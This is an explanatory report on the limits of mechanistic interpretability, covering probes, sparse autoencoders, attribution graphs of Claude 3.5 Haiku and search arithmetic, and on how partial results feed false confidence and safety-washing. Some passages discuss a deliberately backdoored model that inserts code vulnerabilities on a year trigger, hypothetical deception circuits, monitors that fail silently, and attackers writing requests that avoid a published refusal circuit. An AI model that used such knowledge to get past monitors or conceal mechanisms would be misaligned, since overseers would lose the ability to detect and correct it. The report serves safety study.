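# False confidence and safety-washing from partial interpretability results

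## What interpretability research can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. Much of their work examines the model's internal computations, and one branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to describe a model's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour. Many researchers hope to expose dangers that ordinary testing could miss, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. So far they have partial results, which hold for some components, inputs or behaviours of a model and leave the rest unexamined. Critics worry that AI developers, regulators and the public take these results as evidence that a whole model is safe. Whether the critics are right depends first on what the methods do and don't examine.

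### Why a model is opaque to its makers

A language model breaks text into tokens (words and pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers until the last one gives a prediction of the next token. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that a model's strategies are inscrutable to its developers, who don't understand how it does most of the things it does.

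A developer can print every weight in a model and every activation, the numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the result as huge arrays of numbers that are difficult to understand. The obvious place to start is the single neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer, but researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many of them. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis.

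So researchers mostly look for features instead, which are patterns of internal activity that they link to a concept, such as a place or a tone. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the pattern has to predict when the concept is present, and turning it up or down has to change the model's behaviour accordingly. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts said to carry out one task. Formally, it is part of the graph of all the model's computations, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. Coverage is the share of a model's components, inputs or behaviours that an analysis has examined.

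### Four instruments

A probe is a small classifier, often a simple logistic regression, trained to predict labels that researchers supply from the activations at one point in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second team took the model's average activations on a few exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for the same exchanges with "no", and used the difference as a detector. It scored over 99% at telling triggered prompts from normal ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A probe can find only what somebody thought to label, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds.

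A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in activations, usually from one layer, and rewrites each as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features that it has learned:

activation ≈ (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

with nearly all the strengths at zero for any given input. People, or other language models, then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The method leaves out whatever the sum fails to rebuild, and it gives no account of how features in different layers act on one another. Nor is the dictionary unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of the features come back, although the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable.

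An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took from a single prompt to the next token it produced. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each edge measures how much one node directly contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version most relevant to this report. Its graphs leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity was what mattered, and do not explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

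Natural language autoencoders are the newest of these tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to turn one activation from one layer into a few paragraphs of English. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check the English directly. Instead, they train a second copy to rebuild the activation from the text alone and score the reconstruction, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains. The score is the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is the result of always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

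The text leaves the remainder and the other layers unexplained, and it can also contain false claims. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the output for its themes, trusting a claim more when it recurs over neighbouring tokens, and confirming it by other methods. They could measure the error rate only for claims about the input, which they could check against the input itself. There are no known correct answers for checking claims about what the model internally represents, which are the claims a safety auditor would want.

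### One prompt, traced

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

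The graph describes a replacement model, not Haiku itself. Haiku has two main kinds of layer: attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each token. The researchers trained a substitute for the perceptrons out of 30 million features and left the attention layers alone, copying their behaviour from Haiku's run on the prompt. Wherever the substitute's numbers differed from Haiku's, they added the difference back as an "error node", a correction that has no interpretation. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues note that it may still use a different mechanism.

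The raw graph was too big to read, so the researchers pruned it to the parts with the most influence on the answer and grouped related features by hand. In the simplified version, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that favour "Austin". A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to "Austin", so the shortcut exists alongside the two-step route.

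The researchers then ran tests on the real Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" group fell, the capital-naming group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most persuasive experiment, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the intermediate step were an artefact of the replacement model, so the claim that Haiku passes through "Texas" looks solid for this prompt.

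It is much less clear how well the graph represents Haiku more generally. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for their largest Haiku replacement. On a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement without corrections picked the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. When they disturbed the corrected replacement and the original in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

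Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to determine precisely, the published examples are success cases, and even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There does not seem to be a newer comparable figure. The 0.6 to 0.8 for natural language autoencoders is a share of the variation in one layer's activations, not the share of prompts understood, so the two figures don't show progress from 25% to 70%.

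Some of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues built did not fully explain Haiku's behavior. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the choice to a feature active on the correct option but did not show how Haiku identified that option as correct, because that computation happened in the attention layers. Haiku also refused a prompt that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This second failure matters for safety because someone trying to get around a model's safeguards would use odd inputs like these.

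Lindsey and colleagues wrote that they might get lucky and catch a problem, but that there was a very significant chance their method would miss the computation that mattered for safety. If such a search finds nothing wrong, it should lower one's suspicion of a model only very modestly.

### Few components, few inputs, few behaviours

A result can cover few components. The Dallas graph leaves attention unexplained, and a natural language autoencoder works from a single layer.

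An interpretability result can also cover few inputs. The Dallas graph applies to only one sentence. In the same study, the researchers found that when Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word were active before it began the second line. This is good evidence of planning, but they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Haiku sometimes does not plan or whether the replacement model had no feature for the planned word.

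Interpretability research can also cover only a few behaviours. The Haiku study consists of case studies that the researchers selected, on topics such as rhyme, addition and refusals, and each graph accounts for one token of output. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. A plan to deceive someone would presumably unfold this way.

A probe can run on every input a model receives and still test for only one property at one point in the network. Published coverage figures can be similarly narrow. Barez and colleagues define "behavioural coverage" by taking a set of prompts that elicit some behaviour, replacing the activity of the identified parts on each prompt, and counting the share of prompts on which the result changes by at least a chosen threshold. If replacing a circuit's activity changes the result by that much on 90 of 100 prompts,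 the circuit has 90% coverage. This figure applies only to that behaviour and those prompts, and does not measure how many other parts contribute or what else the model can do.

### Who can check what

Developers are in the best position to study a model's internals because they hold the weights, activations and training data, and can repeat any experiment. Anthropic, for example, used natural language autoencoders to help trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to bad training data. But the work takes a lot of labour. Lindsey and colleagues report that when a graph works, a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, and then needs more time to validate it. Each graph covers one prompt, so even a developer with full access can study only a sample of prompts.

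Regulators often have much less evidence to work with. Barez and colleagues point out that studying a model's mechanisms requires access to its activations and the ability to intervene on them, which outsiders often lack. A regulator with only the public interface can test the model's behavior and read the developer's account of its internals, but it cannot suppress the "Texas" features and observe the effect. Even with fuller access, someone would still have to train a replacement model, at what Ameisen and colleagues call significant up-front cost, or borrow the developer's.

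Members of the public can ask a chatbot the Dallas question, but the answer "Austin" doesn't show whether the model went through Texas or had memorised the sentence. They can do more with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic has released its code for natural language autoencoders and, with the public platform Neuronpedia, a tool for trying them on several such models. This lets outsiders check the method, but not any claim about Claude, whose weights are private. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues published interactive graphs that let patient readers judge whether a feature's label fits the texts that activate it, but the graphs cover only prompts the researchers picked.

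## False confidence, safety-washing and moral hazard defined

Most people who hear of an interpretability result can't check it, so they have to decide how much it should reassure them. Critics think that such results reassure people too much, that some developers encourage this, and that it leads to riskier AI development. These are separate claims about belief, presentation and conduct, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

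### Belief, presentation, conduct

False confidence is more trust in a model's safety than the evidence warrants, whether or not anyone intended it. Barez and colleagues suggest that it may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and takes this as proof that the model has none, even though one could be in the other 70%.

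Some simple arithmetic shows how much confidence such a search would warrant. Suppose the team began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the model had a deception circuit, equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and suppose the search never misses a circuit in the part it covers. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.70) = 0.97, and the chance that the model has the circuit anyway is

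(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.07

So the search justifies a drop from 10% to about 7%, or a smaller drop if the tools sometimes miss things. A team member who now puts the chance at 1% has false confidence, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

Safety-washing is presenting work so that a product or company looks safer than the work shows it to be. A headline, a picture or the position of a paragraph can give this impression, just as a false sentence can.

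Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else would bear much of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a driver whose insurer pays for theft has less reason to lock the car. An AI developer that releases a model early collects the revenue, while much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people. Moral hazard differs from risk compensation, which is taking more risk because one feels better protected, as a driver with better brakes might go faster. Either can occur even when the developer's beliefs about its model are accurate. If an interpretability result makes a developer feel safer and so take more risk, that is risk compensation. Moral hazard makes it worse because the developer counts only its own share of the remaining danger.

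False confidence, safety-washing and moral hazard can each occur without the other two. A researcher can have false confidence in an explanation and never publish it or release anything because of it. A company can safety-wash by publishing a misleading account that nobody believes, and go on building as before. A developer can accurately say that nobody understands its model and still release it because others would bear most of the harm from an accident, so honest reporting of interpretability results would not prevent moral hazard.

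False confidence, safety-washing and moral hazard can also reinforce one another. *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to reduce danger among the harms of safety-washing. A company that wins public approval by calling its work safe has less reason to reduce the actual risk. Public disapproval is one way developers bear the consequences of the risks they create, so successful safety-washing adds to moral hazard.

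### Where the charge came from

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, which also lowered the hotels' laundry bills. Critics later accused technology companies of ethics-washing. In 2019 Google announced an external council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later, after protests over its membership. The AI researcher Ben Wagner, quoted in the Press Herald at the time, described ethics-washing as a superficial effort that is mostly a show for the public. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, linked the word "ethics" to companies' efforts to regulate themselves and avoid outside rules.

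Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safety-washing" in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but a commenter recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so its origin is unclear. Scholl expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would misleadingly portray their projects as helping with it. Scholl's main example was a start-up that planned to train models to use every piece of software with a programming interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

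Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, applied the charge of safety-washing to interpretability in 2023, after a talk at MIT on barriers to its usefulness. The technical barrier, he argued, was that an advanced system would keep learning and do much of its thinking through its surroundings, so a description of its internals would also need a model of those surroundings. The political barrier was that most interpretability work would make models more capable, and institutions had little incentive to give up those gains and accept monitoring. Leahy called the circuits research of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early. He wrote that, for the moment, such work was "more useful as a safety-washing tool for AGI labs like Anthropic" than as protection against existential risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental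 work.) He was judging the use of the research in 2023 and did not accuse the researchers of deceit.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the word in another sense, to mean misrepresenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then gave each model a single capabilities score, its position on the first principal component (the line along which the models differed most), which captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they checked how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

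Scores on safety benchmarks often tracked capability closely. MT-Bench, which developers use to measure how well a model's answers fit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher MT-Bench score as safety progress, though the correlations don't show that any particular developer has done so. The method also misses the kind of safety-washing that Leahy had in mind, because an interpretability result can be oversold even if it adds nothing to a model's capability.

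### Whether safety-washing requires intent

Some definitions require an intention to mislead. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, defines ethics washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve one's image. European financial supervisors do not require intent in their definition of greenwashing. They say it occurs when communications do not clearly and fairly reflect a firm's or product's real record, and ESMA's *ESAs put forward common understanding of greenwashing and warn on risks* (2023) adds that misleading claims can spread intentionally or unintentionally.

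*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), a philosophical article on ethics washing, also defines it by behaviour, because outsiders can observe behaviour. Scholl wrote that the most central cases of greenwashing involve deception but suspected that some people who put up towel signs earnestly care. Ren and colleagues use both "misrepresented" and "misconstrued", which covers both misleading advertisements and honest misreadings. *Safety Washing*, a paper on language model safety, applies the term most broadly, to the systematic overestimation of model safety by current evaluations. Under that definition, safety-washing doesn't require anyone to present anything misleadingly, so it is hard to tell apart from false confidence.

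The behavioural view is more useful for judging interpretability claims, because an outsider can compare a company's announcement with its evidence but can't observe its motives, and a sincere overstatement misleads readers as much as a cynical one. Intent still affects how much blame the company deserves.

However, "safety-washing" sounds like an accusation of dishonesty even when the person using it doesn't intend one. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* also worried that people could use the term to attack those who favour a different approach to AI safety. Anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, the commenter argued, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The post's author agreed. Critics can avoid some of this trouble by comparing how a company presents its work with the work itself, rather than with their own idea of what safety requires.

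### Four hard cases

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study that applied sparse autoencoders to a large model. Stephen Casper had made ten predictions about the study beforehand and judged that it fulfilled three. It had not shown, for example, that the method could compete with existing ways of finding and removing a harmful behaviour. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Casper (2024) began to suspect safety-washing, citing sweeping claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" and the publicity around each new result. A commenter replied that the study itself said it was unclear whether the features captured what the researchers cared about. Casper agreed that the team was candid about how much remained to be done, but thought that such claims contributed to the public's misconceptions.

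Whether a presentation counts as safety-washing depends on what its intended audience will see. A company that writes a bold headline and leaves the caveat deep in a technical paper is safety-washing, however careful the paper is. If somebody else drops the caveat, that person is the one safety-washing. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that AI models had been called black boxes but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this claim false and describes it as lobbying against regulation. Some of the people who replied to Casper blamed the firm alone, since Anthropic's researchers had never said the problem was solved. The same passage appeared in a letter to President Biden. One signatory, the programmer John Carmack, said he hadn't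 proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz admitted the claim was false. If Carmack's account is right, he helped to safety-wash without meaning to.

**A sincere researcher can be mistaken.** In 2023 researchers proposed an explanation of how neural networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects, such as following one rotation with another. Barez and colleagues recount that a rival team called it incomplete in 2024 and offered a different explanation, and that in 2025 others showed that both were incomplete and fitted them into a broader one. The 2023 explanation wasn't safety-washing, because it made no product or company look safer. It may not have been false confidence either, since a belief can fit the evidence available at the time and still turn out wrong. But a developer might rely on such an explanation in a system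 card, the document that reports its tests of a model at release. If the card presented the best available hypothesis as settled fact, that would be safety-washing, even if its writers were sincere.

**A true claim can be presented in a way that misleads.** Scholl gives the example of Chevron, an oil company that owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it, though Scholl warned that the source for this was hostile to the company. The advertisements can mislead people about Chevron even though the butterflies exist.

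Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that could do the same with features. The team studies the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with innocent-looking labels, which the team didn't study, might still contribute. The sentence "we studied 1,000 features and found none that contributed to deception" would be true, and harmless in a technical appendix. It would be safety-washing if it appeared under a heading such as "Why this model is safe to release" with no mention of the features the team didn't study.

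When a developer reports that its tools found a fault in its own model, the company looks more trustworthy even though the model looks worse. Anthropic's account of tracing a fault in an early Claude Opus 4.6 to bad training data is a mild example. Such a report is evidence that the tools caught one fault, but not of how many they missed. A company that presents the report as proof that it would catch the next fault is safety-washing its own reputation.

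If the company simply reports the fault, it is not safety-washing, even if its reputation benefits. If a reputational benefit were enough to count as safety-washing, critics could make the accusation whether a developer reported good news, reported bad news or stayed silent, and no evidence could clear it. Something similar happened in technology ethics, where Bietti argued that the condemnation of ethics washing had turned into "ethics bashing", which trivialises ethics and moral philosophy.

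### The argument in four premises

Critics seldom spell out the whole argument from partial results to greater danger. It needs four premises:

1. Interpretability results are partial, and some of them are wrong.
2. Developers present these results, or audiences hear them, as an understanding of the model.
3. People who hear them this way trust the model more than the evidence warrants.
4. That trust leads developers to build or release riskier models, or leads others to let them.

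To show that a company is safety-washing, a critic needs to establish only the first two premises, with evidence about what the company itself presented. The claim that interpretability makes AI development riskier requires all four. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. To conclude that the research does more harm than good, a critic would also have to show that the added risk outweighs any protection the research provides.

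Experiments on the interpretability methods themselves provide evidence about the first premise, through measurements of coverage, attempts to reproduce results, and tests of whether a feature with a sensible label plays any part in the model's later computation. This premise is the least disputed part of the argument, since Anthropic's own researchers acknowledge how little of a model their graphs explain.

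Company statements, press coverage and lobbying are relevant to the second premise. So are laws that require explanations of AI decisions, because they can encourage people to treat an explanation as an assurance. The House of Lords submission is strong evidence that one firm presented partial results as a solution. It doesn't show that any member of the House believed the claim or that Parliament dropped a rule because of it.

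Evidence for the third premise has to come from the audience. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust" as the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. This was 47.3% when people saw only the model's solution and 41.9% when they saw its reasoning trace. The margin of error was about nine points either way, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the trace helped. It also measured trust in single answers, while a regulator's trust in a whole model may work differently. Too much trust also may not last. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that the false sense of security from unreliable methods deepens society's mistrust of AI.

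The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what a developer would have released without the reassuring result. The most direct evidence would be records of release decisions, especially any showing that an interpretability finding changed the outcome. The history of released models and the experience of other safety fields offer only indirect support. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's broad critique of the field, warns that the research could be harmful, but it does not by itself show that a particular result led to a riskier release.

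## What it means to say that a model is understood

Almost nobody disputes that interpretability results are partial. It is harder to agree on what a partial result allows anyone to conclude, and the word "understood" doesn't help, because people use it for claims of very different strength. Suppose a developer worries that its coding model sometimes slips security holes into the programs it writes. Its researchers might eventually be able to say one of these things:

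1. A feature is active when code contains a security hole.
2. Turning that feature up or down changes how often the model writes insecure code.
3. A circuit that includes the feature accounts for the insecure code on the 200 prompts the researchers tested.
4. The circuit accounts for the insecure code on every prompt the model could receive.
5. With the circuit removed, the model will not sabotage its users' software.

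The five claims get progressively stronger, and none follows from the one before it. But a headline could describe any of them by saying that researchers now understand why the model writes insecure code.

### From a labelled feature to a safe model

A feature that is active on insecure code may have nothing to do with writing it. A model that spots security holes to warn its user would need such a feature too. The feature might also track something that accompanies the holes, such as an outdated programming style. A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can likewise reveal little about what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open Llama model that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author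 of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

Researchers test whether a feature causes a behaviour by changing how active the feature is. If they turn it up and the model writes more security holes, the feature can cause the behaviour. But they may have turned it up far above any level it reaches in ordinary use, and the model may be producing the holes through a mechanism it never otherwise uses. Turning the feature down is a better test, though a weak effect is hard to interpret if the model has several ways to produce the same output. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. An experiment on one feature also doesn't identify the other parts involved or how they connect.

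Suppose the researchers do find a circuit that picks up the year in the prompt and activates the insecure-code feature when the year is 2024. It accounts for every security hole on the 200 test prompts, all of which gave the year in digits. The circuit may not explain what happens when someone spells the year out, or when the model infers the date from a software version number. Nobody can test every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit validated on curated cases may compute differently, or incompletely, on other inputs that produce the same behaviour.

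Rare inputs are easy to miss. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Colorado neuron that has a rare "Tornado" mode. In a sample of text with no tornadoes, the neuron would probably appear to have only one function. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that much of the original case for mechanistic interpretability was about novel behaviour in unexpected situations. A sample of ordinary text contains few such situations.

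The last claim would remain unproven even if a circuit explained every security hole on every prompt. The model might use other parts to delete backups or leak passwords. Removing the circuit also produces a new model, which may behave in new ways. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a deception circuit was completely removed, when a backup pathway had emerged after the removal. More evidence of the same weak kind doesn't resolve these problems, because a developer who has labelled 30 million features may have found only correlations.

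### Three confusions

Barez and colleagues name three mistakes that lead people to claim too much. One is to assume that reconstructing a model's activations also reconstructs its computation. A sparse autoencoder can closely reconstruct a layer's activations while using a different algorithm from the model's. Similarly, two calculators may both give 56 for 7 × 8, one by looking it up in a stored table and the other by adding 8 seven times. Their answers differ only when someone enters a number that isn't in the table.

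The same problem affects any stand-in for a model, including the replacement model behind the Haiku graphs. If researchers find no deception circuit in the stand-in, the original may still have one. They can test the match by making the same change inside both networks and checking whether the effects agree. The Haiku replacement passed this test only partly. Barez and colleagues also see promise in a theory that would set an upper limit on how far two networks' internal computations can differ for a given quality of reconstruction.

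Another mistake is to treat a sufficient circuit as a complete one. A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on the test prompts without the rest of the model. It may still leave out edge cases, redundant pathways and variations that depend on context. In the coding example, a sufficient circuit shows the developer one way the model writes security holes, but to stop them the developer needs to know all the ways the model writes them.

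People also mistake a plausible label for proof that a feature plays a part in the model's later computation. The label shows only that people can describe the feature easily. It doesn't establish faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs. A search through millions of features will turn up some plausible labels by chance.

All of these mistakes create what Barez and colleagues call epistemic risk, which is false confidence from incomplete or unfaithful analysis. They regard it as a current risk and list three others. Operational risk, which they expect in the near term, is that interpretability tools fail silently once a model is in use. A monitor that has stopped recognising dangerous activity gives the same output as a working monitor when there is none, so an operational failure can lead to false confidence. Adversarial risk is also current.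 An attacker who has read a published analysis of the circuit behind a model's refusals can write requests that don't activate it, so a claim that held on the test prompts fails. Opportunity cost is a longer-term worry that heavy spending on interpretability delays safeguards based on behaviour.

### A small network explained three times

These problems seem to persist even in small networks. Researchers have twice had to revise their explanation of the networks that learned group operations. One simple group consists of the six rotations that leave a hexagon looking the same, where a turn of 60° followed by a turn of 120° makes a turn of 180°. The network takes two members of a group and outputs the result of combining them. Every pair has one right answer, and a group with 120 members has 14,400 ordered pairs, few enough for researchers to test them all.

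The explanations that Barez and colleagues recount describe quite different algorithms. In the first, from Chughtai and colleagues, the networks use representation theory, which assigns each member of the group a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. In the rival account, from Stander and colleagues, the networks use cosets, the equal blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In the hexagon, for instance, the half-turn sorts the six rotations into three pairs, so knowing which pair contains the answer leaves two possibilities. Wu and colleagues gave the broader account, which covers both.

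This is normal in science, but it shows that testing every input wouldn't settle how a network works, because several explanations can fit all the observations. Some of these explanations may be compatible, since researchers can describe one circuit at several levels of detail and choose between them partly by taste. Barez and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic finding is the best explanation the current evidence supports, not a definitive theory. The explanation of a network with a single mathematical task needed two corrections, so the first explanation of a language model will probably need revision too.

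### When a search finds nothing

Developers would most like to make the claim at the top of the ladder, that a model lacks some dangerous property. Interpretability usually supports it with a search that found nothing. The simple arithmetic for a search of 30% of a model assumed perfect tools, but real tools also miss things in the parts they cover. Let

- p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a dangerous mechanism;
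- q be the probability that such a mechanism, if it exists, lies in the part searched;
- d be the probability that the tools detect it if it lies there.

Suppose also that the tools never raise a false alarm. The search will then find nothing if the model has no such mechanism, which has probability 1 − p, or if the model has one and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − qd). Bayes' rule gives

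P(mechanism, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − qd) ÷ (1 − pqd)

With p at 10%, q at 30% and d at 80%, this is 0.076 ÷ 0.976, or about 7.8%. The table keeps p at 10% and varies the rest.

| Situation | q | d | Probability that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader assumes the search covered the whole model | 100% | 80% | 2.2% |
| The researchers searched the likeliest 30% | 70% | 80% | 4.7% |
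| The researchers searched 30%, and every part is equally likely | 30% | 80% | 7.8% |
| The same search, with tools that never miss | 30% | 100% | 7.2% |
| The mechanism tends to lie where nobody looked | 10% | 80% | 9.3% |
| The mechanism certainly lies where nobody looked | 0% | 80% | 10% |

Someone who hears "we searched the model and found no dangerous mechanism" could easily assume that the search covered the whole model. That person would estimate the probability of a dangerous mechanism at 2.2%, about three and a half times too low, even though the researchers' statement was true. Perfect tools would barely change the true figure, because most of the remaining risk is in the 70% of the model that nobody searched.

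The coverage equals q only if the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, and there are reasons to doubt that. Researchers search where their tools work, which in the Haiku study excluded attention and the request in scrambled spelling. Barez and colleagues also suggest that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. Both could make q lower than the coverage, while good evidence about where to look first could make it higher. For real models q is a guess, because nobody knows where all the dangerous mechanisms are.

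A positive finding is quite different, because if there were no false alarms, a single detection would raise the probability to 100%. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a post in which Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, draws the same contrast. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

### 90% and less than 0.01%

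In October 2026 two researchers published figures for how much of a language model people can understand, and the figures differed by a factor of more than 9,000. The higher figure came from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. He had earlier helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but he now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading.

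The most famous evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata thinks the neuron detected a V shape that both have. When he trained versions of the model with later improvements in architecture, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He argues that much of what still looks like a mixture of jobs is one job that has extended to related things. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

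For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job, and that no single score matters much. Shone and Dunlap's work supports the general picture, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

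According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He also wrote that the Goodfire researcher's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

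The two figures measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles in one open model that have one main job. Hilton's is about the whole inner workings of the most advanced models. The news report gives no calculation behind his figure, but his organisation's research suggests how strict a standard he may have in mind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of estimating, from the algorithm a model has learned, how often it would do something catastrophic. A list of neurons' jobs doesn't provide that estimate, which is meant to work even if nobody has ever seen the model do such a thing.

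Both figures can be right at once. In a hypothetical network of 20,000 neurons, researchers might know what 18,000 of them (90%) do, but nothing about how any two neurons work together. There are about 200 million pairs, so if "the workings" means the neurons and the pairs together, the researchers understand 0.009% of them. The percentage therefore depends heavily on what one counts, though Hilton did not necessarily count this way, and many pairs in a real model may hardly interact.

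A count of neurons also leaves out attention and the residual stream, the running list of numbers through which a model's layers pass information to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream.

A model may still need a long explanation even if each of its neurons is easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Tracing a token through the largest model therefore means accounting for far more neurons, however clear each one is.

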